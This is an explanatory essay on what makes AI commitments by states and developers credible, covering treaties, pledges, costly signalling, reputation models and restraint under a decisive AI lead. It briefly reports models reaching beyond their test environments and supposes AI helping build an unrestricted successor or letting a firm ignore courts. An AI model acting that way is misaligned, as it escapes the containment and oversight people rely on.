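# Binding and voluntary commitments on AI, and what makes them credible

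## What a commitment is and when it is believed

A commitment is a party's statement that it will or will not do something in the future. Governments and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now make many commitments, such as to test models before release, let outside auditors in, or warn another country of a dangerous accident. Other people then have to decide how much to rely on them. A company may slow its own work because a rival has promised to slow down too, and a legislature may not pass a law because the industry has promised to regulate itself. Both give something up because of a promise, and they get nothing in return if it is broken.

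Commitments are hard to believe mostly because incentives can change after they are made. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of research on why states keep their agreements, Simmons (2010) observes that nearly every theory of credible commitment assumes that it can be rational to make a promise today, but that one or both parties will probably have an incentive to break it later. This can happen even when everyone promised sincerely. Because potential partners can foresee the temptation, they may turn down agreements that would have left both sides better off, and even a party that fully intended to keep its word loses those benefits.

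In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a US military project, Google announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it withdrew the promise, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical landscape. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Wildeford leaves open whether the change was justified, but objects that a company can drop such a promise at any time, for any reason, and may face no consequences.

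A credible commitment is one that others have good reason to expect the party to keep, even when breaking it becomes tempting. Temptation matters because almost any promise survives while the party has no reason to break it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, uses a slightly different test, under which a commitment is credible if adversaries believe it. But adversaries can believe a worthless promise or doubt a sound one, so game theorists also ask whether keeping the commitment would be rational when the time came.

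### Three forms and two kinds of promiser

A binding commitment creates a legal duty, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Treaties do this for states, and statutes do it for the people and companies under them. The leading AI example is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024. A pledge is a formal, public commitment that creates no legal duty of its own. One example is the accord on frontier AI that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. A cooperative framework is looser than a pledge and sets up ways to talk, report or share practices, with few or no specific duties. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes one example, a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up, also in September 2026.

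Who makes the promise also matters. No one can legally bind a state without its consent, and a state that has signed a treaty takes on its full duties only by ratifying it. A legislature, however, can impose duties on a developer without its consent. Where there is no law, a developer answers mainly to its customers, staff and investors, and it faces competitors who may not have promised anything.

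A government that promises restraint in AI is promising partly on behalf of firms it does not run. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their incentives may differ from those of their home state. Foreigners may not distinguish between a government and its country's firms. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

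### Why binding and credible are different things

The three forms can't be ranked by reliability with treaties at the top, because "binding" describes the legal status of a promise, while "credible" describes what others can reasonably expect. Simmons notes that most treaties have no strong outside enforcement. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe formally binding "political treaties" that the parties expect one another to abandon if interests or circumstances change. A signed treaty may not even be in force. The Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis.

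A commitment can be credible without being binding. Many technical standards have no legal force, yet states follow them because each gains by doing what it expects the others to do.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately define the legal character of an agreement by its rules and procedures and not by compliance, because otherwise nobody could investigate whether legal form makes parties more likely to comply. They also separate legal form from content, since an expressly non-binding declaration can have the same substance as a treaty, word for word. Legal form may still add to credibility, for instance if other states react more harshly to a broken treaty than to a broken pledge, but this needs evidence and cannot be inferred from the word "binding".

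### Sincerity, incentive and ability

The credibility of a promise depends on whether the promiser means it, will still have an interest in keeping it when tempted to break it, and is able to keep it. A promise can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and each failure has a different remedy.

Sincerity is hard to judge from outside, and it may not last. International relations theorists use a state's "type" to mean characteristics that others cannot observe, such as how willing it would be to exploit an advantage. Their standard models assume that a state's type stays fixed. Patell and Guest think this is unrealistic, because decision-makers can be replaced or can come to want different things, perhaps especially as great power comes within reach. They call this problem "type shift". Even knowing exactly what a president or chief executive intends today would not establish what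 they or their successors will intend later.

Incentives can change even when intentions do not. Patell and Guest call one version of this "power shift". If AI made one country far stronger than the rest, it would have more to gain from breaking its word, and the others would be less able to make it regret doing so. Knowing the promiser's current motives is then of limited use, and the promiser has to alter its own future choices by making a breach either unprofitable or impossible.

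Credibility also depends on the ability to keep a promise, which discussions of trust tend to overlook. In the White House accord, companies undertake to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that three of the signatories had already disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A company can make this promise in good faith and still fail, because making AI systems reliably refuse certain actions remains, in Patell and Guest's judgement, an unsolved technical problem. States face a similar difficulty. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that Washington and Beijing could notify each other of serious incidents only after each had required its own companies to report them. Heavier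 penalties do little to help a promiser who is unable to comply, but money, technical progress or a narrower promise might.

### When it pays to keep a promise

The incentive question has a simple arithmetic core. Let G be what a party would gain by breaking its promise, p the chance that others catch the breach, and L what the party would lose if they did. The expected loss from breaking the promise is p × L, so the promise is worth keeping when

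G ≤ p × L

Suppose that breaking a promise would earn a company $100 million, and that discovery would cost it $400 million in fines and lost business. If the chance of discovery is 0.2, the expected loss is $80 million, so the company breaks the promise and comes out $20 million ahead on average. If the chance is 0.3, the expected loss is $120 million, and the company keeps the promise. The tipping point is 0.25. Somewhat better inspection is therefore enough to change what the company does, even if its character and the penalty stay the same. A larger penalty could have the same effect, but at a 0.2 chance of discovery, the loss would have to be at least $500 million.

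Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that when others are sure to notice a breach, the punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain, regardless of how badly the breach hurt the victim. They illustrate this rule with a model of two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement, and that punish cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threatened suspension of only two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension supports a cut of at most about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts get deeper. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but there is a ceiling wherever the only available punishment is to stop cooperating, because L can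 never exceed what the cooperation was worth.

The formula assumes that a party caught in a breach keeps the gain. If discovery wipes out the gain instead, the party collects G only when it is not caught, and the condition becomes (1 − p) × G ≤ p × L. With the same figures, the tipping point drops from 0.25 to 0.2. This second version fits a forbidden facility that inspectors can have dismantled, while the first fits a head start over competitors, which is difficult to hand back.

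Any of these quantities can change after signing. If the gain in the example rises from 100 to 150, a 0.3 chance of discovery is no longer enough, and the chance must be at least 0.375. This is a numerical example of power shift. In the worst case, L shrinks at the same time.

The condition also affects how much a good record of compliance shows. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds equally few in a district that cut rehearsals and one that did not, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they may comply so often because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Similarly, if a developer has kept only promises that required little change, its record is very weak evidence that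 it will keep a more demanding one.

### What the formula leaves out

This account omits inability to comply, since no value of L makes an impossible promise possible. It also omits conviction. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, object to treating governments as if they continually recalculated the costs and benefits of every treaty. Analysis takes resources and officials work by routine, so they normally follow the rule, and anyone inside a ministry who proposes an outright violation must do a lot of persuading. Chayes and Chayes argue that states also act from a real sense of obligation, which would explain why they take such care over the wording of what they sign. In their view, wilful breach is infrequent.

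It is hard to say how often states break their commitments. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey by Robert Keohane of two centuries of American foreign relations, in which he found only forty theoretically interesting cases where a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in doubt. That could mean that states are conscientious or, equally, that they seldom promise anything they might later find inconvenient, as the orchestra story suggests. Chayes and Chayes concede that no count could settle the general question, and ask how one would score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait while respecting its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They treat states' tendency to comply as a useful assumption for improving compliance, not as a finding.

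The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a breach, which is often not the case. During the Cold War the United States accused the Soviet Union every year of violating arms control treaties. Chayes and Chayes judge that all but one of the charges were open to argument, the exception being a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Vague wording thus lowers p, and better surveillance cannot fix this, because others may see the act clearly and still be unable to show that it broke the promise.

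### Obligation, precision and delegation

How much room an agreement leaves for such disputes depends on its design. Abbott and colleagues describe agreements along three dimensions:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of law.
- **Precision** is the degree to which the rules define, without ambiguity, the conduct they require, permit or forbid.
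- **Delegation** is the degree to which the parties have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree and can be high while the others are low. Abbott and colleagues classify some well-known agreements as follows.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
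| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | Moderate to high | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

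The dimensions can substitute for one another to some extent. A national competition law can use a phrase as loose as "restraint of trade" because courts decide what it means case by case. Such courts are rare between states, and the parties mostly interpret their own duties, so their agreements need more precise wording. But precise rules are not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues note that drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour might go slower under a sign reading "drive slowly" than under a 55-mile limit, and detailed rules also create specific loopholes.

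The AI agreements differ in their legal force, their precision and how compliance with them could be checked. The Council of Europe convention will impose legal obligations once it is in force, but *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, from London's Doughty Street Chambers, describes its language as largely encouragement. In that respect it resembles the Vienna Convention. The White House accord has no legal force, but it calls for an independent outside auditor. The American and Chinese governments would still have to agree on how serious an AI incident must be before one notifies the other. Without such a threshold, neither could show that the other had wrongly failed to report an incident.

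## How costly signals show that a promise is meant

A developer that intends to test its next model thoroughly and one that intends to skip the tests can publish the same promise. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk", because the speaker gives up nothing by making them. If companies benefit from being believed, an insincere company has as much reason to make the promise as a sincere one, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind about whether the company means it. If half the companies in an industry are sincere and every company makes the promise, the chance that any one of them means it is still a half.

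Cheap talk fails to show sincerity only when sincere and insincere parties want the listener to believe the same thing. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) models two states that bargain over two issues without knowing which issue the other values more. A state that says it cares more about the first issue gives up its chance of concessions on the second. That loss makes the statement believable, even though it is only words. A promise to behave safely or peacefully usually carries no such loss by itself, so the promiser has to add a cost that an insincere party would not accept.

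### The separating condition

Such a signal reveals sincerity when

cost to a sincere party < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere party

The first inequality makes the signal worth sending for a party that means its promise, and the second makes it not worth sending for a party that does not.

Suppose a company will win a government contract worth 30 if officials believe its safety promise, and it can signal that it means the promise by letting outside inspectors into its offices. Inspections would cost an honest company 10 in staff time and delays, but a dishonest one 40, because it would also have to hide or fix whatever the inspectors might find. With the contract, the honest company would come out 20 ahead and the dishonest one 10 behind. Only honest companies would invite inspectors, so officials can believe the promise of any company that does. Game theorists call this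 outcome "separating" because the two types of company behave differently.

If concealment becomes easier and the dishonest company's cost falls to 20, it gains 10 by inviting the inspectors too. Officials then learn nothing from the invitations, because every company sends one, even though the cost to honest companies is the same as before. This is a "pooling" outcome, in which both types of company do the same thing.

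A signal can therefore be very expensive and still not show whether a promise is sincere. If inspections cost both companies the same, both would pay up to 30, so paying would not distinguish them. A bigger signal helps only if its cost deters the insincere party but not the sincere one. In the failed example, inspections 1.6 times as extensive would cost the honest company 16 and the dishonest one 32, so only the honest company would pay for them.

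The example also assumes that both companies gain equally from being believed. A dishonest company may gain more, because it plans to exploit the trust. If it stood to gain 90, even the original cost of 40 would not deter it.

In practice, a costly signal usually makes sincerity more likely without proving it, since some insincere parties will also find the signal worth sending. If half of all companies are sincere, and every sincere company but only one in four insincere companies sends the signal, then a company that sends it has an 80 percent chance of being sincere, up from 50 percent before it did so.

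### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) gives the standard account of how governments create such costs. A leader who wants to convince a rival that their country would fight over some interest can do so in two ways. Tying hands means creating a penalty for backing down later, typically by issuing a public threat. If the leader then fails to act, voters punish them, which Fearon calls "audience costs". Sinking costs means spending money straight away that can't be recovered whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops.

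In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never create or incur costs and then fail to respond when a rival challenges them. Yoder explains why this holds for tied hands. A leader who will fight does not expect to back down, and so can make the cost of doing so as high as possible. A threat that risks less then looks like weakness, so a bluffer would have to risk as much as a leader who meant it. Fearon treats it as a puzzle that leaders in real crises sometimes bluff despite this reasoning.

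He also finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. If the threat succeeds, a leader loses nothing by having tied their hands, whereas sunk costs are lost even when the threat works. But a leader with tied hands can no longer back down easily. If the rival challenges anyway, perhaps because it has tied its own hands, both sides may prefer fighting to retreating.

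Tying hands raises the loss from a detected breach (L in the condition G ≤ p × L), which gives even an insincere party a reason to keep its word. Sinking costs does not change G, p or L, and can only reveal what the party wanted when it incurred those costs.

### Installment costs and reducible costs

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on later conduct. A party bears a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, while a tied-hands cost falls in the future and depends on what the party does. Two more combinations are possible. An installment cost falls in the future whatever the party does. A reducible cost falls now, but the party can offset it later by keeping its promise.

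CSET applied all four types to AI in 2023. The examples below follow or adapt its suggestions.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Effect of later conduct | Example for a state | Example for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Falls only if the party breaks its promise | Announcing limits on its military use of AI | Publicly committing to test its models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building national facilities for testing AI | Building expensive testing systems of its own |
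| Installment costs | Later | None | Keeping account for years of how data centres use AI chips | Paying for continuing verification of its systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Party recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its promise | Designing military AI around human control from the start | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well, but it fits sunk costs and installment costs less well, because a party bears those even if it keeps its promise.

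Many signals combine several types. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year. In a commercial example, the AI developer Anthropic delayed releasing its Claude model until another company had launched a similarly capable product, giving up whatever it would have earned in the meantime. A party may be able to stop paying installment costs, a weakness that sunk costs don't have. A developer's pledge to fund safety tests for ten years is itself a promise, and the developer may need to tie its hands to make it credible.

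Reducible costs may explain why modest gestures are sometimes credible. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel from its base in Cuba. The evacuation would have reduced American losses in a war, even though it would not have helped win a battle, so it was worth more to a government that was prepared to fight. Shortly before the Soviet leader Khrushchev proposed a settlement, his intelligence service reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties.

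To test whether people respond to these differences, Quek ran four experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one of the four signals at a cost of 0, 2 or 10, then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, but a high-cost signal was much more credible. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. Leaving the countries unnamed kept participants' opinions of real countries from affecting their ratings, but it also removed the history and rivalry that would influence how a real government interprets a threat.

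The AI examples are harder to interpret than bomb shelters or evacuations. A company that invests in interpretable models may be preparing to keep a safety promise, or it may want a better product. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research into getting AI systems to follow written rules. Developers and governments want such systems anyway, so only spending beyond what they would have spent by default is good evidence of their intentions.

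### Do leaders pay for backing down?

A public threat commits a leader to act only if the public would punish a retreat. Historical cases are poor evidence of whether it would, because leaders who expect severe punishment will avoid making threats they might not carry out. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, therefore placed experiments inside public opinion surveys. The basic comparison is between a president who threatens force and then backs down and a president who stays out of the conflict from the beginning. Both end up with the same policy, so any difference in public approval is the penalty for making a threat and not carrying it out.

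Tomz found such a penalty under a wide range of conditions, and it grew the further the leader escalated before backing down. People throughout the population imposed it, especially politically active citizens, who have the greatest potential to influence policy. Preliminary evidence suggested that people objected because they cared about the reputation of their country or its leader.

Even a real penalty for backing down may be too small to make a threat credible. If backing down would lower a president's approval by ten points and an unpopular war would lower it by fifteen, the president would lose less by backing down, and a rival who knew this would not believe the threat. Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not weigh audience costs against the costs of going to war. His study uses two large survey experiments to measure presidential approval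 after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) objected more broadly that leaders usually avoid threats that leave them no way out, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. Trachtenberg's historical study of a dozen great-power crises, which Quek cites, found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

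Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders avoid clear threats because they would be punished for breaking them. Few leaders in the historical record would then have suffered for bluffing, since those with the most to lose would not have bluffed. This reply explains the shortage of punished leaders well, but it is less convincing against Trachtenberg, who looked for signs that the mechanism had affected crises at all. Unlike the historical record, the surveys isolate the effect of an empty threat, but they ask people about hypothetical events. Overall, the evidence that audience costs exist is stronger than the evidence that they decide crises. And if leaders prefer vague wording, even a public that values consistency may have no clear promise to hold them to.

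### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Most of this research concerns resolve, the willingness to bear costs to carry out what one has said. Commitments on AI are more often promises of restraint, such as not deploying a dangerous system or not using a technological lead against others. According to Yoder, the political scientist Andrew Kydd distinguishes these two problems as bargaining and reassurance. In bargaining, states know that they have a conflict and try to settle it, while in reassurance they try to reveal their motives early enough to avoid one.

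Reassurance matters because of the security dilemma. A state that arms for its own protection can look to its neighbours as if it is preparing to attack, and they may arm in response. No state can be sure whether another prefers mutual cooperation or would rather exploit a partner that cooperates. Kydd describes how states could build trust in stages, signing a trade treaty first and a security treaty once the first has gone well. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the disagreement over how far reassurance can go. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about one another. Their critics reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a signal that meets the separating condition, being costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk.

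Yoder doubts that such a signal is always available, for three reasons. One is that signals of restraint put sincere parties at risk. A government can show that it means to fight by buying weapons, which it can then use, but a peaceful government that gives up weapons becomes more vulnerable to everyone, including third parties that have promised nothing. If that risk outweighs the benefit of being believed, even a sincere government won't send the signal.

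A rising state's threats also become more believable, because a state that is willing to fight today will probably be even more willing once it is stronger. Its cooperation is harder to interpret, since it may be cooperating only because it is still weak. American observers faced this difficulty with China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but even a hostile China would have had good reason to cooperate while its economy grew.

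Finally, observers may not know which wider aims lie behind a state's action. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources or national identity, which matter little to the United States, or a wish to control shipping routes, which matters a great deal. A state with hostile aims will encourage the harmless interpretation. In bargaining, it would instead want to reveal what it valued most, to obtain concessions on those issues.

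AI adds to this ambiguity. States have sometimes tried to reassure others by investing only in defensive weapons, but this works only if everyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose AI models make a programme's purpose harder to judge, because their broad abilities make civilian models cheap to adapt for military use.

Audience costs may not help much either. Kydd suggested that leaders could constrain themselves by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, but Yoder objects that this would also restrict them in dealing with hostile third parties. Hawkish voters may not mind if their leader breaks a promise of peace, although Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, argue that they should mind if they value consistency between words and deeds. According to Yoder, experiments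 have found that audience costs are either weaker for assurances than for threats or absent. Patell and Guest, however, cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Because the findings conflict, a government would be unwise to rely on public anger alone to make its promises of restraint believable.

Yoder suggests ways that reassurance could still work. A declining power could, for example, contain a rising one to a limited degree no matter how the rising power behaves. A hostile state would then gain less by pretending to be friendly, since it would meet some opposition either way. Alternatively, the declining power could withdraw from a region and watch what the rising power does with its new freedom.

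### Promising not to exploit an AI lead

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, studies the hardest version of the problem, in which AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage" over the rivals it wants to reassure. They define this as the ability to get its way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They accept that such an advantage would be difficult to achieve and may be impossible. But a government that feared the United States would gain one might start a preventive war to stop it.

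The analysis uses a game adapted from Fearon's. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and a rival then decides whether to start a preventive war that would harm both. If the rival holds back, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Sunk costs fail completely as signals in this game. Suppose that war would cost the United States 20, and that exploiting the advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. An aggressive government that pretended to be restrained would avoid the war and later gain the 100, so it would prefer immediate war only if the signal cost more than 120. But a restrained government would also rather fight a war costing 20 than send that signal. The same holds for any other numbers, because the aggressive government always has more to gain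 from being trusted. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Unlike the separating condition, tying hands can work without the rival finding out which type of government it faces. If exploiting the advantage brought a penalty of at least 100, both types would hold back. Reducible costs can have the same effect if the government can recover them only by keeping its promise.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments would have little leverage after such a power shift. Patell and Guest think the leader would still have some reason to keep the promise, since ruling by force could be less attractive than prospering peacefully, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

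One proposal for a more tangible penalty is for the United States to place AI chips in a country over which it has little control, while continuing to use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would be a form of escrow, in which a third party holds valuable property as security. But a loss that seems large today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI, and an aggressive government might recover the property by force. Another proposal would automatically disable important American assets if the United States struck first. This has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic mechanism would have to be very hard to trigger with false evidence, or a rival could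 use it to disable the assets when no strike had occurred.

Any signal short of such a penalty is less convincing, because the government could change or change its mind. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by fighting a preventive war and 200 if the United States used the advantage against it. The rival would do better to attack if it thought a restrained United States had more than a 20/200, or 10 percent, chance of turning aggressive. A large enough penalty would remove this worry, because it would hold back an aggressive government too.

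"Foreclosure guarantees" would go further and make exploitation difficult or impossible. One version would ensure that American AI systems lacked certain abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Another would ensure that they refused to use those abilities, even if their operator ordered it. A third would use weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, or that switched themselves off inside a rival's territory.

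Such a guarantee would fully reassure rivals if they could be certain of it, but they would have to verify both that the known AI systems complied and that no secret ones existed. An AI system that could not attack anyone might still contribute to research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Trying to make the limits permanent would create other dangers, since developers may need to correct an AI system's goals if they turn out to be wrong.

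Patell and Guest also propose steps that need no new technology:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.
- The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint.
- Congress could strengthen its control over the use of force, provided that it chose its definitions carefully. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An automated first strike might have fallen outside it.

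They consider each of these steps inadequate alone, and hope that several together might be enough.

They think the difficulty of making restraint credible depends on what rivals believe. If a rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to exploit it, credible restraint would be very difficult, though perhaps achievable with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. It would be easier if the rival were uncertain. Suppose the rival in the example above sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that it would then exploit it. The combined risk is 15 percent, which is above the 10 percent threshold for war. Signals that reduced only the last figure to 30 percent would lower the combined risk to 9 percent, so the rival would no longer have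 reason to attack, even though it would still distrust the United States.

This is easier to achieve than full trust, and it is the best argument for the strategy. It also assumes that rivals will interpret the signals roughly as Washington intends.

### How observers misread signals

Experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, randomly assigned high resolve to some participants and found that they were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. Sinking costs was therefore informative about a sender's resolve, but receivers did not use that information and did not give way as the senders expected.

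A signal can also convey something the sender did not intend. CSET warns that when the United States promotes AI based on democratic values, it may alienate partners who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. Measures meant to show restraint can also alarm rivals. Patell and Guest note that if the Pentagon revised its rules on autonomous weapons, rivals might conclude that it knew of a coming breakthrough and speed up their own programmes.

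Automation makes it harder to tell a deliberate act from an accident. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving when an AI-directed system shoots down an aircraft by mistake than when a person does. They may want to punish the other country for letting a machine make a lethal decision. A government could therefore face retaliation for an act it did not intend.

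Companies pose a further problem, because their safety announcements can also be good advertising. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, these partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic offered participants $100 million in credits to use the model.

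Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, dismissed the warnings about Mythos as "fear-based marketing", in the words of Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The announcement did attract attention. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype* describes how the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing about a war with Iran to tell his readers about the model. But Altman was hardly a neutral judge, and a warning that is good for business can still be accurate.

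Withholding a model costs a company the same sales whether it fears the model or only wants publicity, but a company that fears the model also values preventing harm. Under the separating condition, withholding is therefore evidence of sincerity only if the lost sales are worth more than the publicity and goodwill. Outsiders can rarely measure either, although the longer a company holds back a model that customers would pay for, the harder it becomes to explain the decision as advertising.

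## When reputation holds a party to its word

A party's reputation is what others expect of it based on its past behavior. Patell and Guest describe two ways a good reputation can make a promise more credible. Rivals may be more inclined to believe a government with a record of restraint. A government that values its reputation also has something to lose by breaking its word, which raises L in the condition G ≤ p × L. But a good reputation is only worth protecting if the party will still need others' trust later.

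### Repeated dealings

Suppose two developers agree to warn each other about dangerous flaws they find in their models. Each gets a payoff of 3 in every round that both keep the agreement. A developer that breaks it gets 5 in that round, because it uses its rival's warnings and gives none of its own. The rival then stops cooperating for good, and each gets 1 in every later round.

Let w be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. If w is 0.8, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.4 today, and the same payoff a round later is worth 1.92. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

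3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

and breaking it now is worth

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

The developer does at least as well by keeping the agreement when 3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or

w ≥ 0.5

The developer gains 2 once from a breach and loses 2 in every round after that. At a weight of 0.5, those losses are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on today, which add up to exactly 2.

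The calculation so far assumes that the relationship never ends. If there is only a chance c of another round, the developer multiplies the weight w by c, and the condition becomes w × c ≥ 0.5. With a weight of 0.9 and a relationship that is certain to continue, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it 14. If the chance of continuing is 0.5, the product is 0.45, and keeping the agreement is worth about 5.5 and breaking it about 5.8. Cooperation then fails, even though the developer is as patient as before, because it is less likely to face the punishment.

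Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to cheat from the start, both will cheat, no matter how much they care about the future.

### When one side expects to pull ahead

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified in 2026 in a lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises. He said the first company to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, would have a very big advantage and a growing lead, according to the Associated Press' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Patell and Guest warn that if one state had a lead like that, other states would have little leverage over it, because states hold one another to account through repeated dealings.

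In the model, the possibility of a decisive lead lowers c, the chance of another round in which the other side can still punish a breach. The leader's gains from the lead don't affect whether it keeps the agreement, provided they are the same whether or not it kept its word beforehand. A party with a weight of 0.9 will keep the agreement until the chance of such a lead reaches about 44 percent per round, so an unlikely or distant lead does little to weaken it.

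Whether cooperation survives depends heavily on the length of a round, which is the time others need to discover a breach and respond. Suppose a party values each coming year at 0.9 of the one before and sees a 10 percent chance each year of gaining a decisive lead. Multiplying 0.9 by the 0.9 chance that no such lead emerges gives 0.81 per year. If a round lasts three years, the total is 0.81³, or about 0.53, and cooperation survives. If it lasts four, the total falls to about 0.43 and cooperation fails. Faster detection can therefore partly make up for a future that has become less certain.

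A lead can also make the punishment milder. If the party expected to get 2 after a breach instead of 1, it would need a weight of at least 0.67. If it expected to get 3, as much as it gets from cooperating, no weight below 1 would be enough.

Even the party that expects to fall behind has less reason to keep its word. If both sides knew in which round one would take the lead, neither would gain from cooperating in the round before it. With no cooperation to protect in that round, they would have no reason to cooperate in the one before it either, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date prevents this reasoning from starting.

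Reputation does less to hold a party to its word when that party expects a decisive lead that is likely to come before others could detect and punish a breach. This is truer of states than of companies, because a company that had left its competitors behind would still face courts, a government and its own staff, unless its AI allowed it to ignore them too.

### Do states really have reputations?

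A 1965 US Defense Department memo attributed 70 percent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2016, *What American Credibility Myth?*). Researchers disagree about whether rivals pay attention to a country's reputation. Most of the research concerns a reputation for resolve, not one for keeping promises.

Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), used findings from psychology to argue that a state that retreats does not gain a reputation for weakness among its adversaries, because they attribute the retreat to the circumstances of the crisis. When a state stands firm, which they dislike, they attribute it to the state's character, so Mercer allows that a reputation for resolve can form. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied the decisions of Nazi leaders in the 1930s and of American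 policy-makers during the Cold War. He found no evidence that either group used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what that opponent would do. He argues that leaders looked at the balance of power and the interests at stake.

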